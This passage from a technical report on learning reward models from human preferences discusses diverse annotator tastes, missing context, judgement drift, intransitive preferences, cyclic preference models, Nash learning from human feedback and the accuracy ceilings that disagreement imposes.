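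They also prove what the standard method learns when every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up. It ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. One consequence is that the ranking of two outputs can depend on a third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has an example with two equally common types of user, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

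| Response | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average value | Average win rate without Response 3 | Average win rate with Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | just under 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | just over 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | lowest |

The win rates count a comparison of a response with itself as 50%. Response 2 is slightly ahead at first. Both types of user prefer Response 1 to Response 3, but type A users prefer Response 3 to Response 2. Adding Response 3 to the data therefore puts Response 1 ahead, although nobody's opinion of Responses 1 and 2 has changed. So the ranking a reward model learns can depend on which bad reports a developer happened to include.

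Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it acts like independent noise that is equally strong for every output, the resulting mistakes cancel out and the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. They also prove that no method can find the ranking by average value in general from comparisons alone, however many there are.

An experiment with real labels shows the practical effect. In one widely used data set, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each group's labels and on both together, without indicating which criterion each annotator had used. They then tested the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

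| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. It was also less accurate on helpfulness than the model trained on helpfulness alone.

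### Why pairwise labels can't reveal the groups

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that if each person compares only one pair of outputs, it is impossible in general to find the groups with different preferences in the data and learn a score for each, even with infinitely many people.

The proof is short. Suppose a person's score for a report is a weight β times some feature of the report, such as its length. Half of the people have weight β and the other half have the opposite weight, −β. If two reports differ in length by d, the share of people who choose the longer one is

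½ × sigmoid(βd) + ½ × sigmoid(−βd) = ½

because sigmoid(x) and sigmoid(−x) always add up to 1. The result is 50% for every pair of reports and for every value of β. A population with two fiercely opposed groups therefore produces exactly the same labels as one where nobody cares about length.

Asking people to choose the best of three reports solves this problem. Suppose the reports are short, medium and long, with lengths of −1, 0 and 1 on some scale, and β is 2:

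| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half want long, half want short | 44% | 12% | 44% |

In a divided population, the medium report is rarely anyone's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from econometrics to show that choices among three or more options are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, if scores are weighted sums of known features and the options vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly concludes that choices among three options can reveal how preferences for different outputs are correlated, which pairwise choices can't.

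Three-way choices may improve little on pairs in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. For the opposed personalities, a method that sorts users into groups was 58% accurate with three-way choices, and 52% and 55% accurate with pairs. With the users' true personalities and plenty of data, accuracy was 76% and 77%. Reading three long reports also takes longer than reading two, although experts in Hwang and colleagues' study did rank three at a time.

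The other solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, so that a model can learn that person's weights directly. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so this is hard to do for long reports.

### Stating the context

When people disagree because they imagine different readers or purposes, developers can tell them which to imagine. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how much stating the context helps a model predict preferences. They had GPT-4 Turbo write requests, each with two responses and two contexts, so that a different response is better in each context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If a student is writing it for a nutrition class, the response with nutritional facts and history is better, but if the student is preparing for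 a business competition, the response about sales and the pizza industry is better.

Without the context, no model can do better than guess, because each response is right half of the time. With it, accuracy rose sharply:

| Model | No context | Context states what matters | Context describes the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
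| Reward model trained on similar examples (7 billion) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

People agreed with the intended answer on 97% and 95% of the samples they checked. So preferences that seem random can become highly predictable once everyone knows what the output is for.

However, Pitis and colleagues built these examples so that the context would determine which response was better. The effect was much smaller on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where adding a context that GPT-4 guessed for each request raised the trained reward model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had preferred, its contexts raised accuracy to 90.9%, but they could reveal the preferred response. Either GPT-4's guesses were often wrong, or much of the unpredictability in real votes comes from something other than missing context.

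Pitis and colleagues divide the error in a predicted score gap into two parts:

error ≤ (error when the model knows the true context) + (change in the predicted gap from using the guessed context instead)

A more detailed context makes the preference easier to predict but the context harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is B", which would make predicting the preference trivial but guessing the context as hard as the original problem. Stating the context makes preferences easier to learn only if the context is easier to find than the preference itself. This seems plausible for a report, since "for a board deciding whether to enter the Indian market" is a short phrase that affects hundreds of choices about what to include.

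A chatbot can ask the user for the missing context, but model judges may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues looked at six underspecified requests where one chatbot had asked for clarification while others answered directly. The judge marked the clarifying question down in five of the six. In a larger comparison, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of the request and 6.9 to responses that asked which one the user meant.

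A model may ignore context it has been given. Pitis and colleagues told models to give poor responses higher ratings because the goal was to find bad examples. In 39% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the response that Chatbot Arena users had preferred, and a smaller version of Llama 3 Instruct did so in 70%. These are old models, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

### The same person at another time

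People's own judgments also change over time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

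All three percentages are exact eighths, so they could come from as few as eight scores. They also concern scores, which can shift without changing which proposal the expert prefers, as when every score rises by one point. Since no score moved by more than one point, two proposals that were originally three points apart could not have swapped places. This kind of drift mainly affects close pairs, but developers such as Lv and colleagues choose close pairs on purpose.

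Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and used the descriptions to adjust a small language model to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine experts, adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate than using only the expert's professional background. Adding them helped for one expert and made no difference for another. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have described criteria they adopted after scoring the proposals. The method may also have been bad at using written criteria, since it was designed for editing facts.

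Older evidence suggests that people don't always know why they prefer something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost, but when asked why, nobody mentioned the position.

Showing outputs in random order prevents a position effect from favouring one system, but the effect still adds noise. Suppose a reader adds one point to whichever report they read last, and Report A is truly one point better than Report B. The reader chooses A 88% of the time after reading it last and 50% after reading it first. The average is 69%, below the 73% that a one-point gap would produce without the position effect. A reward model trained on these choices would estimate the gap at 0.8 points. It would still rank A above B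 but would need more labels to do so reliably.

### What else is on offer

Preferences also depend on whether people judge options together or separately. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 against $19). But among people who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new offered more ($24 against $20). Without a comparison, they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they could see that a torn cover was a flaw.

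Annotators usually compare two reports, but a user normally receives one. If Hsee's result carries over to reports, preference pairs give too much weight to qualities that people notice only side by side, such as the number of sources, and too little to flaws that stand out in a single report. The annotators' choices are reasonable, since the comparison gives them useful information. But even a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly could be wrong about which report a user would be happier to receive.

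Adding a third option can also change which of the original two a person chooses. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered people a basic camera for $170 or a better one for $240, and half chose each. When the researchers added a third camera for $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and only 22% chose the cheapest, apparently because people avoid extremes.

In Simonson and Tversky's experiment, people's own choices changed, so no fixed score for each camera can explain them. In the earlier example with three responses and two types of user, only the learned ranking changed, while each person's opinions stayed fixed. The effect complicates studies that use three-way choices to identify groups, because the proof assumes that a third option doesn't change how people compare the other two. In the camera experiment, a population that cared only about a good compromise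 could look like one with a particular taste for mid-priced cameras.

### Mistakes that readers share

Confident writing seems to lead annotators to make the same mistakes, which more labels can't fix. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one, without telling the annotators. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the texts, and another rated their overall quality. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

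The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than texts written in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

People also gave more assertive texts higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good texts may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher ratings. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

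In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers a text that a model had written for a different request. Its obvious irrelevance shouldn't affect whether its statements were true, but the workers marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. They seem to have let an overall impression influence their answers to specific questions. This is a problem for any attempt to learn people's reasons by asking them to rate each quality separately.

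Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source also had little effect on overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered a text's rating and found that refusing to answer had by far the largest effect. Annotators can see a refusal at once, but checking facts takes effort. If they don't check, more labels will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to treat factual errors as unimportant.

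### Which effects have researchers measured on long texts?

Most of this evidence comes from studies of short texts or consumer goods. The effects may be larger for long reports in some cases and smaller in others.

| Effect | What researchers tested | What might change with a long report |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes | Chatbot responses and AI-written research reports | Reports can differ in more ways, so more tastes matter |
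| Missing context | Chatbot responses | The request leaves more unsaid, such as what decision the report is for |
| Changes over time | AI-written business proposals | Readers may notice different parts on a second reading |
| Position | Stockings | Readers may forget much of the first report by the end of the second |
| Judging together or apart | Dictionaries | Two long texts are hard to compare side by side, so people may judge each one almost separately |
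| Other options | Cameras | Reports have no obvious middle option unless they differ mainly in length or detail |
| Confident tone | Summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides | There are more claims to check and less time for each |

The evidence that people's tastes in long reports differ comes from the study by Hwang and colleagues. The study had only two experts per question, so it can't show how much of their disagreement came from taste and how much came from one of them missing something.

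## Can preferences run in circles?

Economists call preferences intransitive if they run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can represent them, but they can come from perfectly sensible judgements. Suppose three research reports compare like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Depth | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

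Report A beats report B on accuracy and readability, B beats report C on accuracy and depth, and C beats A on depth and readability. A reader who always prefers the report that wins on two of the three criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Scores that rank the reports A, B, C match the preferences for A over B and B over C, but not for C over A. No other order does better, so 67% is the highest pairwise accuracy a single score can reach on these reports. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on the three pairs does even worse, because each report wins once and loses once. The model therefore scores all three the same and gives each report a 50% chance of winning every comparison.

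### One reader or three

The same table can describe three readers instead of three criteria. One reader ranks the reports A-B-C, another B-C-A, and the third C-A-B. Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May applied the same reasoning to a single person. He asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them made circular choices. May had designed the three partners to make this likely, so the result shows that people can have circular preferences but doesn't measure how often they do.

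If a developer keeps only the majority's choice, three readers who disagree and one reader with circular preferences produce identical labels. If the developer gave each of the three readers a separate reward model, one score per report would be enough, but that wouldn't help with the single reader.

Circular preferences can come from a simple rule, such as choosing the report that wins on at least two of accuracy, depth and readability. A model that can already judge those three criteria could learn this rule from a few examples. Cycles are therefore a problem for the assumption that one score is enough, but they aren't evidence that preferences are complicated.

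### How often would majorities cycle by chance?

Suppose three readers rank three reports at random. Each reader has six possible rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The majority's choices form a circle only if the readers hold the three rankings in the table, no matter which reader holds which (six combinations), or the three reversed rankings (another six). The chance of a circle is 12/216, or 5.6%. With very many readers it rises to about 8.8%.

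The number of reports makes a much bigger difference. With 25 readers and random rankings, simulations give these chances that no report beats all the others, which can only happen if there is a cycle:

| Reports | Chance that no report beats all the others |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to a single reader who prefers whichever report wins on more criteria. If the rankings on different criteria are unrelated, going from three criteria to a very large number raises the chance of a cycle among three reports only from 5.6% to 8.8%. Long reports may give readers more criteria, but that alone wouldn't make cycles common.

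### A proof that cycles are almost certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, it is possible to score the reports so that the majority's choice has the higher score in every pair, unless there is a cycle. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

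A simple case shows why the chance of a cycle grows so quickly. Suppose three readers each rank 300 reports at random, and we divide the reports into 100 groups of three. Each group has a 94.4% chance of containing no cycle, so the chance that all 100 groups are free of cycles is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3%. There is therefore probably a cycle somewhere, but most choices need not be part of one.

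The proof by Liu and colleagues requires at least three readers who each rank all the outputs independently and without ties. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model. In that model, every output has a weight, and a reader picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way. The weights must stay between fixed limits, so no output can be overwhelmingly more popular than another.

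These conditions are less damaging to reward models than the conclusion suggests. In the Luce model, the chance that a reader ranks A above B is

weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A single score therefore predicts perfectly how readers in general divide over any two outputs. The cycles appear because a panel of a few readers can, by chance, vote differently from readers in general.

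Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so that 67% of readers prefer A to B and 80% prefer A to C. A panel of three readers produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, but a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. Adding readers doesn't help when all the weights are equal, but then readers in general are evenly split on every pair, so there is no majority preference to learn. The proof therefore shows that a score can't reproduce every vote of a small panel. Developers need a score that predicts what other readers will want, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

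Real preferences are also far from random. If A is more accurate, deeper and more readable than B, almost everyone prefers A. Even when readers disagree, the pattern of their disagreement may prevent cycles. For example, if reports differ only in length, and each reader prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal length, the majority's choices can't form a cycle.

Elections give some idea of how often large groups produce cycles. Cycles appeared in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests constructed from real ranked ballots, each with at least 350 voters. In polls on a website that lets people rank options, they appeared in 17% of those with at least 10 votes but only 1.2% of those with at least 300, as one would expect if many cycles came from having few voters. Preferences over reports may differ from preferences over candidates, but these figures are a better starting point than assuming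 random rankings.

### Do individual people have circular preferences?

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps and the chance of winning rose slightly with each step. When people compared neighbouring gambles, the chances looked almost the same and many chose the larger prize. But when they compared the two ends of the series, the difference in chances was obvious and they chose the gamble more likely to win.

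Someone who ignores small differences in accuracy could also have circular preferences among reports. Suppose one report has 2 errors and is dull, another has 4 and is livelier, and a third has 6 and is the liveliest. A reader who overlooks a difference of two errors chooses the report with 4 errors over the one with 2, and the report with 6 over the one with 4. But a difference of four errors is hard to overlook, so the reader chooses the report with 2 errors over the one with 6.

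Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this kind of evidence in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). Tversky recognised that people don't always make the same choice twice, so he tested whether someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C also usually chooses A over C. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a person can fail this test without ever having circular preferences.

Suppose a reader ranks the reports only by accuracy on some days, only by depth on others, and only by readability on the rest. If the three kinds of day are equally common, the reader chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 67% of the time. The reader has an ordinary ranking on any given day, even though the combined choices look like a circle.

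A different test allows for changing rankings:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any ranking of the three reports agrees with either one or two of these three choices, so the sum for a person who switches between rankings must be between 1 and 2. The reader whose priorities change from day to day has a sum of exactly 2, which is within this range. A reader who counts criteria in the same way every day has a sum of 3, so switching between rankings can't explain that reader's choices.

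Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many studies of intransitive choice, including Tversky's, were consistent with models in which people switch between transitive rankings. On this account, apparent cycles may arise because what people want changes from one choice to the next, not just because they make careless mistakes. This is more specific than saying that apparent cycles are noise, as the result is sometimes summarised.

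Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, though. A reader with circular preferences who makes the wrong choice 35% of the time has a sum of 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, and passes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares the method with an alternative that separates random errors from real preferences. Later experiments of this kind found few people who followed the pattern Tversky described.

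Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six repetitions of Tversky's gambling experiment and still saw a regular pattern. They used a model in which people compare two gambles on one feature at a time and add up the differences, where a large difference can count for more or less than its size would suggest. The model fitted most people's choices very well and correctly predicted that many of them would fail Tversky's test. This doesn't contradict Regenwetter and colleagues, who accept that people fail Tversky's test but deny that failing it proves their preferences are circular.

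How people compare options also seems to affect how often their preferences form cycles. *Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity* reports four experiments with consumer products in which people's choices were more transitive when they thought about three people who would like each product than when they thought about three of its features. Annotators who compare reports criterion by criterion might therefore produce more cycles than those who form an overall impression, though nobody seems to have tested this with reports.

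### Cycles over long texts

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people's preferences over long texts are circular, and existing data sets usually can't show it. Lv and colleagues kept only two research reports per request, and a cycle needs at least three. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank three reports at a time, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. With only two experts per question, the majority's choices couldn't form one either.

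Repeating Tversky's experiment with reports would also be hard. He had people choose between the same two gambles 20 times. At 12 minutes per comparison, one reader would need 12 hours to compare each of the three pairs among A, B and C 20 times, and would remember the earlier choices. More practically, researchers could ask many readers to compare all three pairs once or twice, for many sets of three reports. They could then check how often individual readers' preferences run in a circle, and how often the majority's do.

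Cycles would have to be common to reduce a reward model's accuracy by much. When the three readers vote on A, B and C, a predictor that always picks the majority's choice in each pair gets 67% of their votes right. A single score for each report can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs, so it gets 67% right on those two and 33% on the third, an average of 56%. This 11-point loss is the largest possible when every reader has a consistent ranking. Even if 8.8% of sets of three reports were like this, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1 point.

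The loss is larger if individual readers have firm circular preferences, because a score then mispredicts a third of the choices in each cycle. At the same rate of 8.8%, this would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The reward models in WorldPM mispredicted around 30% of chatbot users' choices, so cycles are unlikely to be the main cause of those errors.

### From one number to an arrow

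Some researchers have nevertheless built models that can represent cycles. The simplest way is to have the model read two outputs together and predict which one people prefer. But comparing every pair among 10 reports this way takes 45 predictions, and the model has to read two long texts for each one. The prediction can also change depending on which report the model reads first.

The General Preference Model avoids these problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each output's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two numbers, x and y, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The preference for A over B is then

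s(A over B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

and the sigmoid function turns s into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping A and B changes the sign of s, which mathematicians call skew-symmetry. It guarantees that the chance of preferring A and the chance of preferring B always add up to 100%.

Three arrows of equal length, pointing in directions a third of a turn apart, represent the cycle:

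| Report | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The formula gives s = 0.87 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the model predicts a 70% chance that the first report in each pair is preferred. If y is the same for every report, the formula reduces to the difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. With enough numbers per output, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It still processes each output only once, so comparing every pair among 10 reports takes 10 passes.

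To test the General Preference Model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues made four small data sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that an AI model had rated for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They looked for responses that ranked differently on different criteria, then chose which criterion decided each pair so that the labels formed a circle. The General Preference Model got 100% of the choices right in all four data sets. Bradley-Terry models, which give each response a single score, got between 50% and 63%. The most such a model can get on cycles of three is 67%.

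This shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not how common they are. The preferences came from the way the researchers combined AI ratings, not from people. Ranking the responses by the sum of their four ratings would never produce a cycle.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A model with only two numbers per output has trouble when one report is clearly better than the rest. Suppose Report D beats A, B and C. In the arrow picture, D can only beat reports whose arrows lie within the half-turn counterclockwise from its own, but A, B and C point in directions all the way around the circle. Adding more numbers makes room for D. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, have a more direct solution, which is to add an ordinary score to the formula:

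s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

D can then have a high score r while the arrows represent the cycle among the other three. Huang and colleagues call this the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. They also built their test cycles from UltraFeedback, each with a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, as the models learned to recognise the best response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model recognised the best response sooner than the General Preference Model and was more accurate at the end.

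The gains on ordinary benchmarks are much smaller. The table shows the best result for each type of model, using base models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, and in most of RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four.

| Benchmark and who ran it | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
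| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 2 billion | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 7.4 points over Bradley-Terry with the smaller base model, but the gain shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained all the models, mainly because their Bradley-Terry model was better. On RewardBench 2, the General Preference Model was hardly better than Bradley-Terry. The hybrid model's lead of about 1 point is also uncertain, because small design choices can have effects of a similar size. For example, removing a constraint on the length of the arrows raised accuracy by 0.6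 points in one of the larger hybrid models.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that people's preferences are circular, because a model with more numbers per output might be easier to train or might represent ordinary quality better. If the arrows in a model represented only cycles, they would average out to zero. Huang and colleagues found that the arrows in one of their models didn't, so those arrows may also contain part of the ordinary ranking. Researchers therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how circular the preferences in a data set are.

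Both teams also trained language models on these preferences and had model judges compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After three rounds of training, the General Preference Model led to more wins than Bradley-Terry in all four of Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons. But the responses were also 17% to 65% longer, and when the scores were adjusted for length, it did worse in all four, by 1 to 4 points.

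The hybrid model did better than Bradley-Terry even after the adjustment, with 44.8% against 40.1% in the best case. However, Huang and colleagues got this result with a schedule that gave the cyclic part less weight than the ordinary score, with none in the first round and less than half its normal weight in the third. In a separate test with the larger preference model, this schedule gave a win rate of 41.9%, against 40.6% for equal weights and 38.7% for a schedule that favoured the cyclic part. The ordinary ranking seems to be the more useful part of the signal, at least early in training.

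### Choosing what to write when there is no best report

If most readers prefer report A to B, B to C and C to A, it isn't clear which one a system should learn to write. Whichever it writes, most readers would prefer one of the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats this as a game between two systems, each trying to write the report that people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither system can do better by changing its strategy.

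In the three-report example, the equilibrium is to write each report a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes A, the system ties when it writes A, wins 33% of the time with B, and 67% with C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against a rival that always writes B or always writes C, so no rival can win more than half the time. A system that always wrote A would win only 33% of the time against a rival that always wrote C.

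If one report beats all the others, the equilibrium is always to write that one. Ordinary RLHF doesn't guarantee this, even when there are no cycles. Liu and colleagues give an example with five readers:

| Readers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
| Three | Report 3 | Report 1 | Report 2 |

Report 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Nash learning chooses it. A reward model gives Report 1 the highest score because readers rank it higher on average. It isn't clear that Nash learning makes the better choice here, since two of the five readers rank Report 3 last and none rank Report 1 last.

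Liu and colleagues see the variety of outputs as an advantage of Nash learning, because a system that always writes the same report ignores everyone who would prefer a different one. But each user still gets a report at random, which may not suit them. If the cycle comes from three readers with different priorities, it would be better to find out the user's priorities.

Nash learning is also harder to do. A system that only learns to beat its latest version could itself go in a circle, switching from A to C to B and back to A. The 2023 method reduces this risk by having the system compete against a mixture of its current and original versions. Its developers proved that a simplified form reaches the equilibrium, and they tested the method on short summaries. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in a simpler method, where the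 system competes against itself, and adds a stabilising step. For long reports, training would also require comparing many pairs of texts, and a developer would have to justify this extra work without knowing whether readers' preferences over reports are circular at all.

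## What is the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when people disagree?

Circular preferences would probably lower a reward model's accuracy by a few points at most, but ordinary disagreement can lower it far more. If 70% of readers prefer report A to report B, even the best predictor, which picks A, will be wrong about the other 30%. The accuracy ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy any predictor could reach given such disagreement.

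The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which people agree with each other. Researchers often assume the two are equal, which would mean that a model that reached the agreement rate had nothing left to learn. Most data sets, such as the research reports that Lv and colleagues collected, can't show how much higher the ceiling is.

### The reports and the rubric generator

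Lv and colleagues wanted requests that required research, so they built a network of linked facts from web pages and had a language model write requests that connected several of those facts. Human reviewers and a language model then picked the best two AI-written reports for each request, so the 71.4% agreement rate applies to pairs of fairly good reports. People would probably agree more often about pairs chosen at random.

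Sixteen experts judged the 5,651 pairs, with three votes per pair, for an average of about 1,060 judgements each. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' choices on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs. If one report was better in some ways and worse in others, the experts were to prioritize how well each report answered the request, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence.

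Lv and colleagues trained the rubric generator on these pairs. For each request, it writes about 13 weighted criteria. A model judge rates each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the weighted average is the report's score. In training, the generator received a reward of +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it didn't. It could also receive rewards for rubrics that a model judge rated as well designed.

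Lv and colleagues tested the generator on a tenth of the pairs, which it had not seen in training:

| Method | Accuracy on the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| One human-written rubric for all requests | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing between the two reports | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each request | 60.8% |
| Trained rubric generator | 65.7% |

With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that the generator has closed most of the gap and its remaining errors come mainly from ambiguous pairs, not limits of the model.

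### Why agreement is not the ceiling

Suppose a share p of experts prefers report A. Two experts agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The best way to predict one expert's choice is always to name the more popular report, which is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

| Experts who prefer A | Two experts agree | Best prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
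| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best predictor always picks the report that more experts prefer. Its accuracy is at least as high as the rate at which two experts agree, because an expert sometimes chooses the less popular report.

A data set contains many pairs with different values of p, and researchers usually know only the average agreement, a. If the experts vote independently, the ceiling for predicting one expert's vote lies between

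a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 71.4%, this gives a range from 71.4% to 82.7%. Lv and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their agreement rate. The two ends of the range correspond to very different sets of reports:

- In the 83–17 case, 83% of experts prefer the same report in every pair. A predictor that always names that report is right 82.7% of the time.
- In the coin-flip case, all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and are evenly split on the rest. A predictor can get all of the 43% right but only half of the others, which makes 71.4%.

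Agreement between people therefore equals the ceiling on accuracy only if they are unanimous or evenly split on every pair. That seems unlikely for research reports, where one is often somewhat better than the other.

The same calculation works for individual topics. The order of the reports was random, so chance agreement is about 50%, and the upper end of the range is (1 + √kappa) / 2.

| Topic | Kappa | Implied agreement | Ceiling for one expert's vote |
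|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75.2% | 75.2% to 85.5% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 73.8% | 73.8% to 84.5% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71.4% | 71.4% to 82.7% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 68.6% | 68.6% to 80.5% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67.4% | 67.4% to 79.5% |

Experts agree more about law than about the arts, but a reward model's maximum accuracy could still be higher for the arts. This would happen if a moderate majority of experts preferred one report in most pairs of arts reports, while experts were either unanimous or evenly split on each pair of legal reports.

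### Predicting a majority is easier

Lv and colleagues tested the rubric generator on the majority's choice, whereas the 71.4% compares one expert with another. A majority of three chooses the more popular report more reliably than one expert does, so it is easier to predict. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular report, a majority of three chooses it with probability

3m² − 2m³

In the 83–17 case this is 92%. In the coin-flip case, majority voting doesn't help, because the majority's choice is still random when people are evenly split on a pair.

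| Measure | 83–17 case | Coin-flip case |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Ceiling for one expert's vote | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| A fourth expert agrees with the majority of three | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Ceiling for the majority of three | 92.1% | 71.4% |

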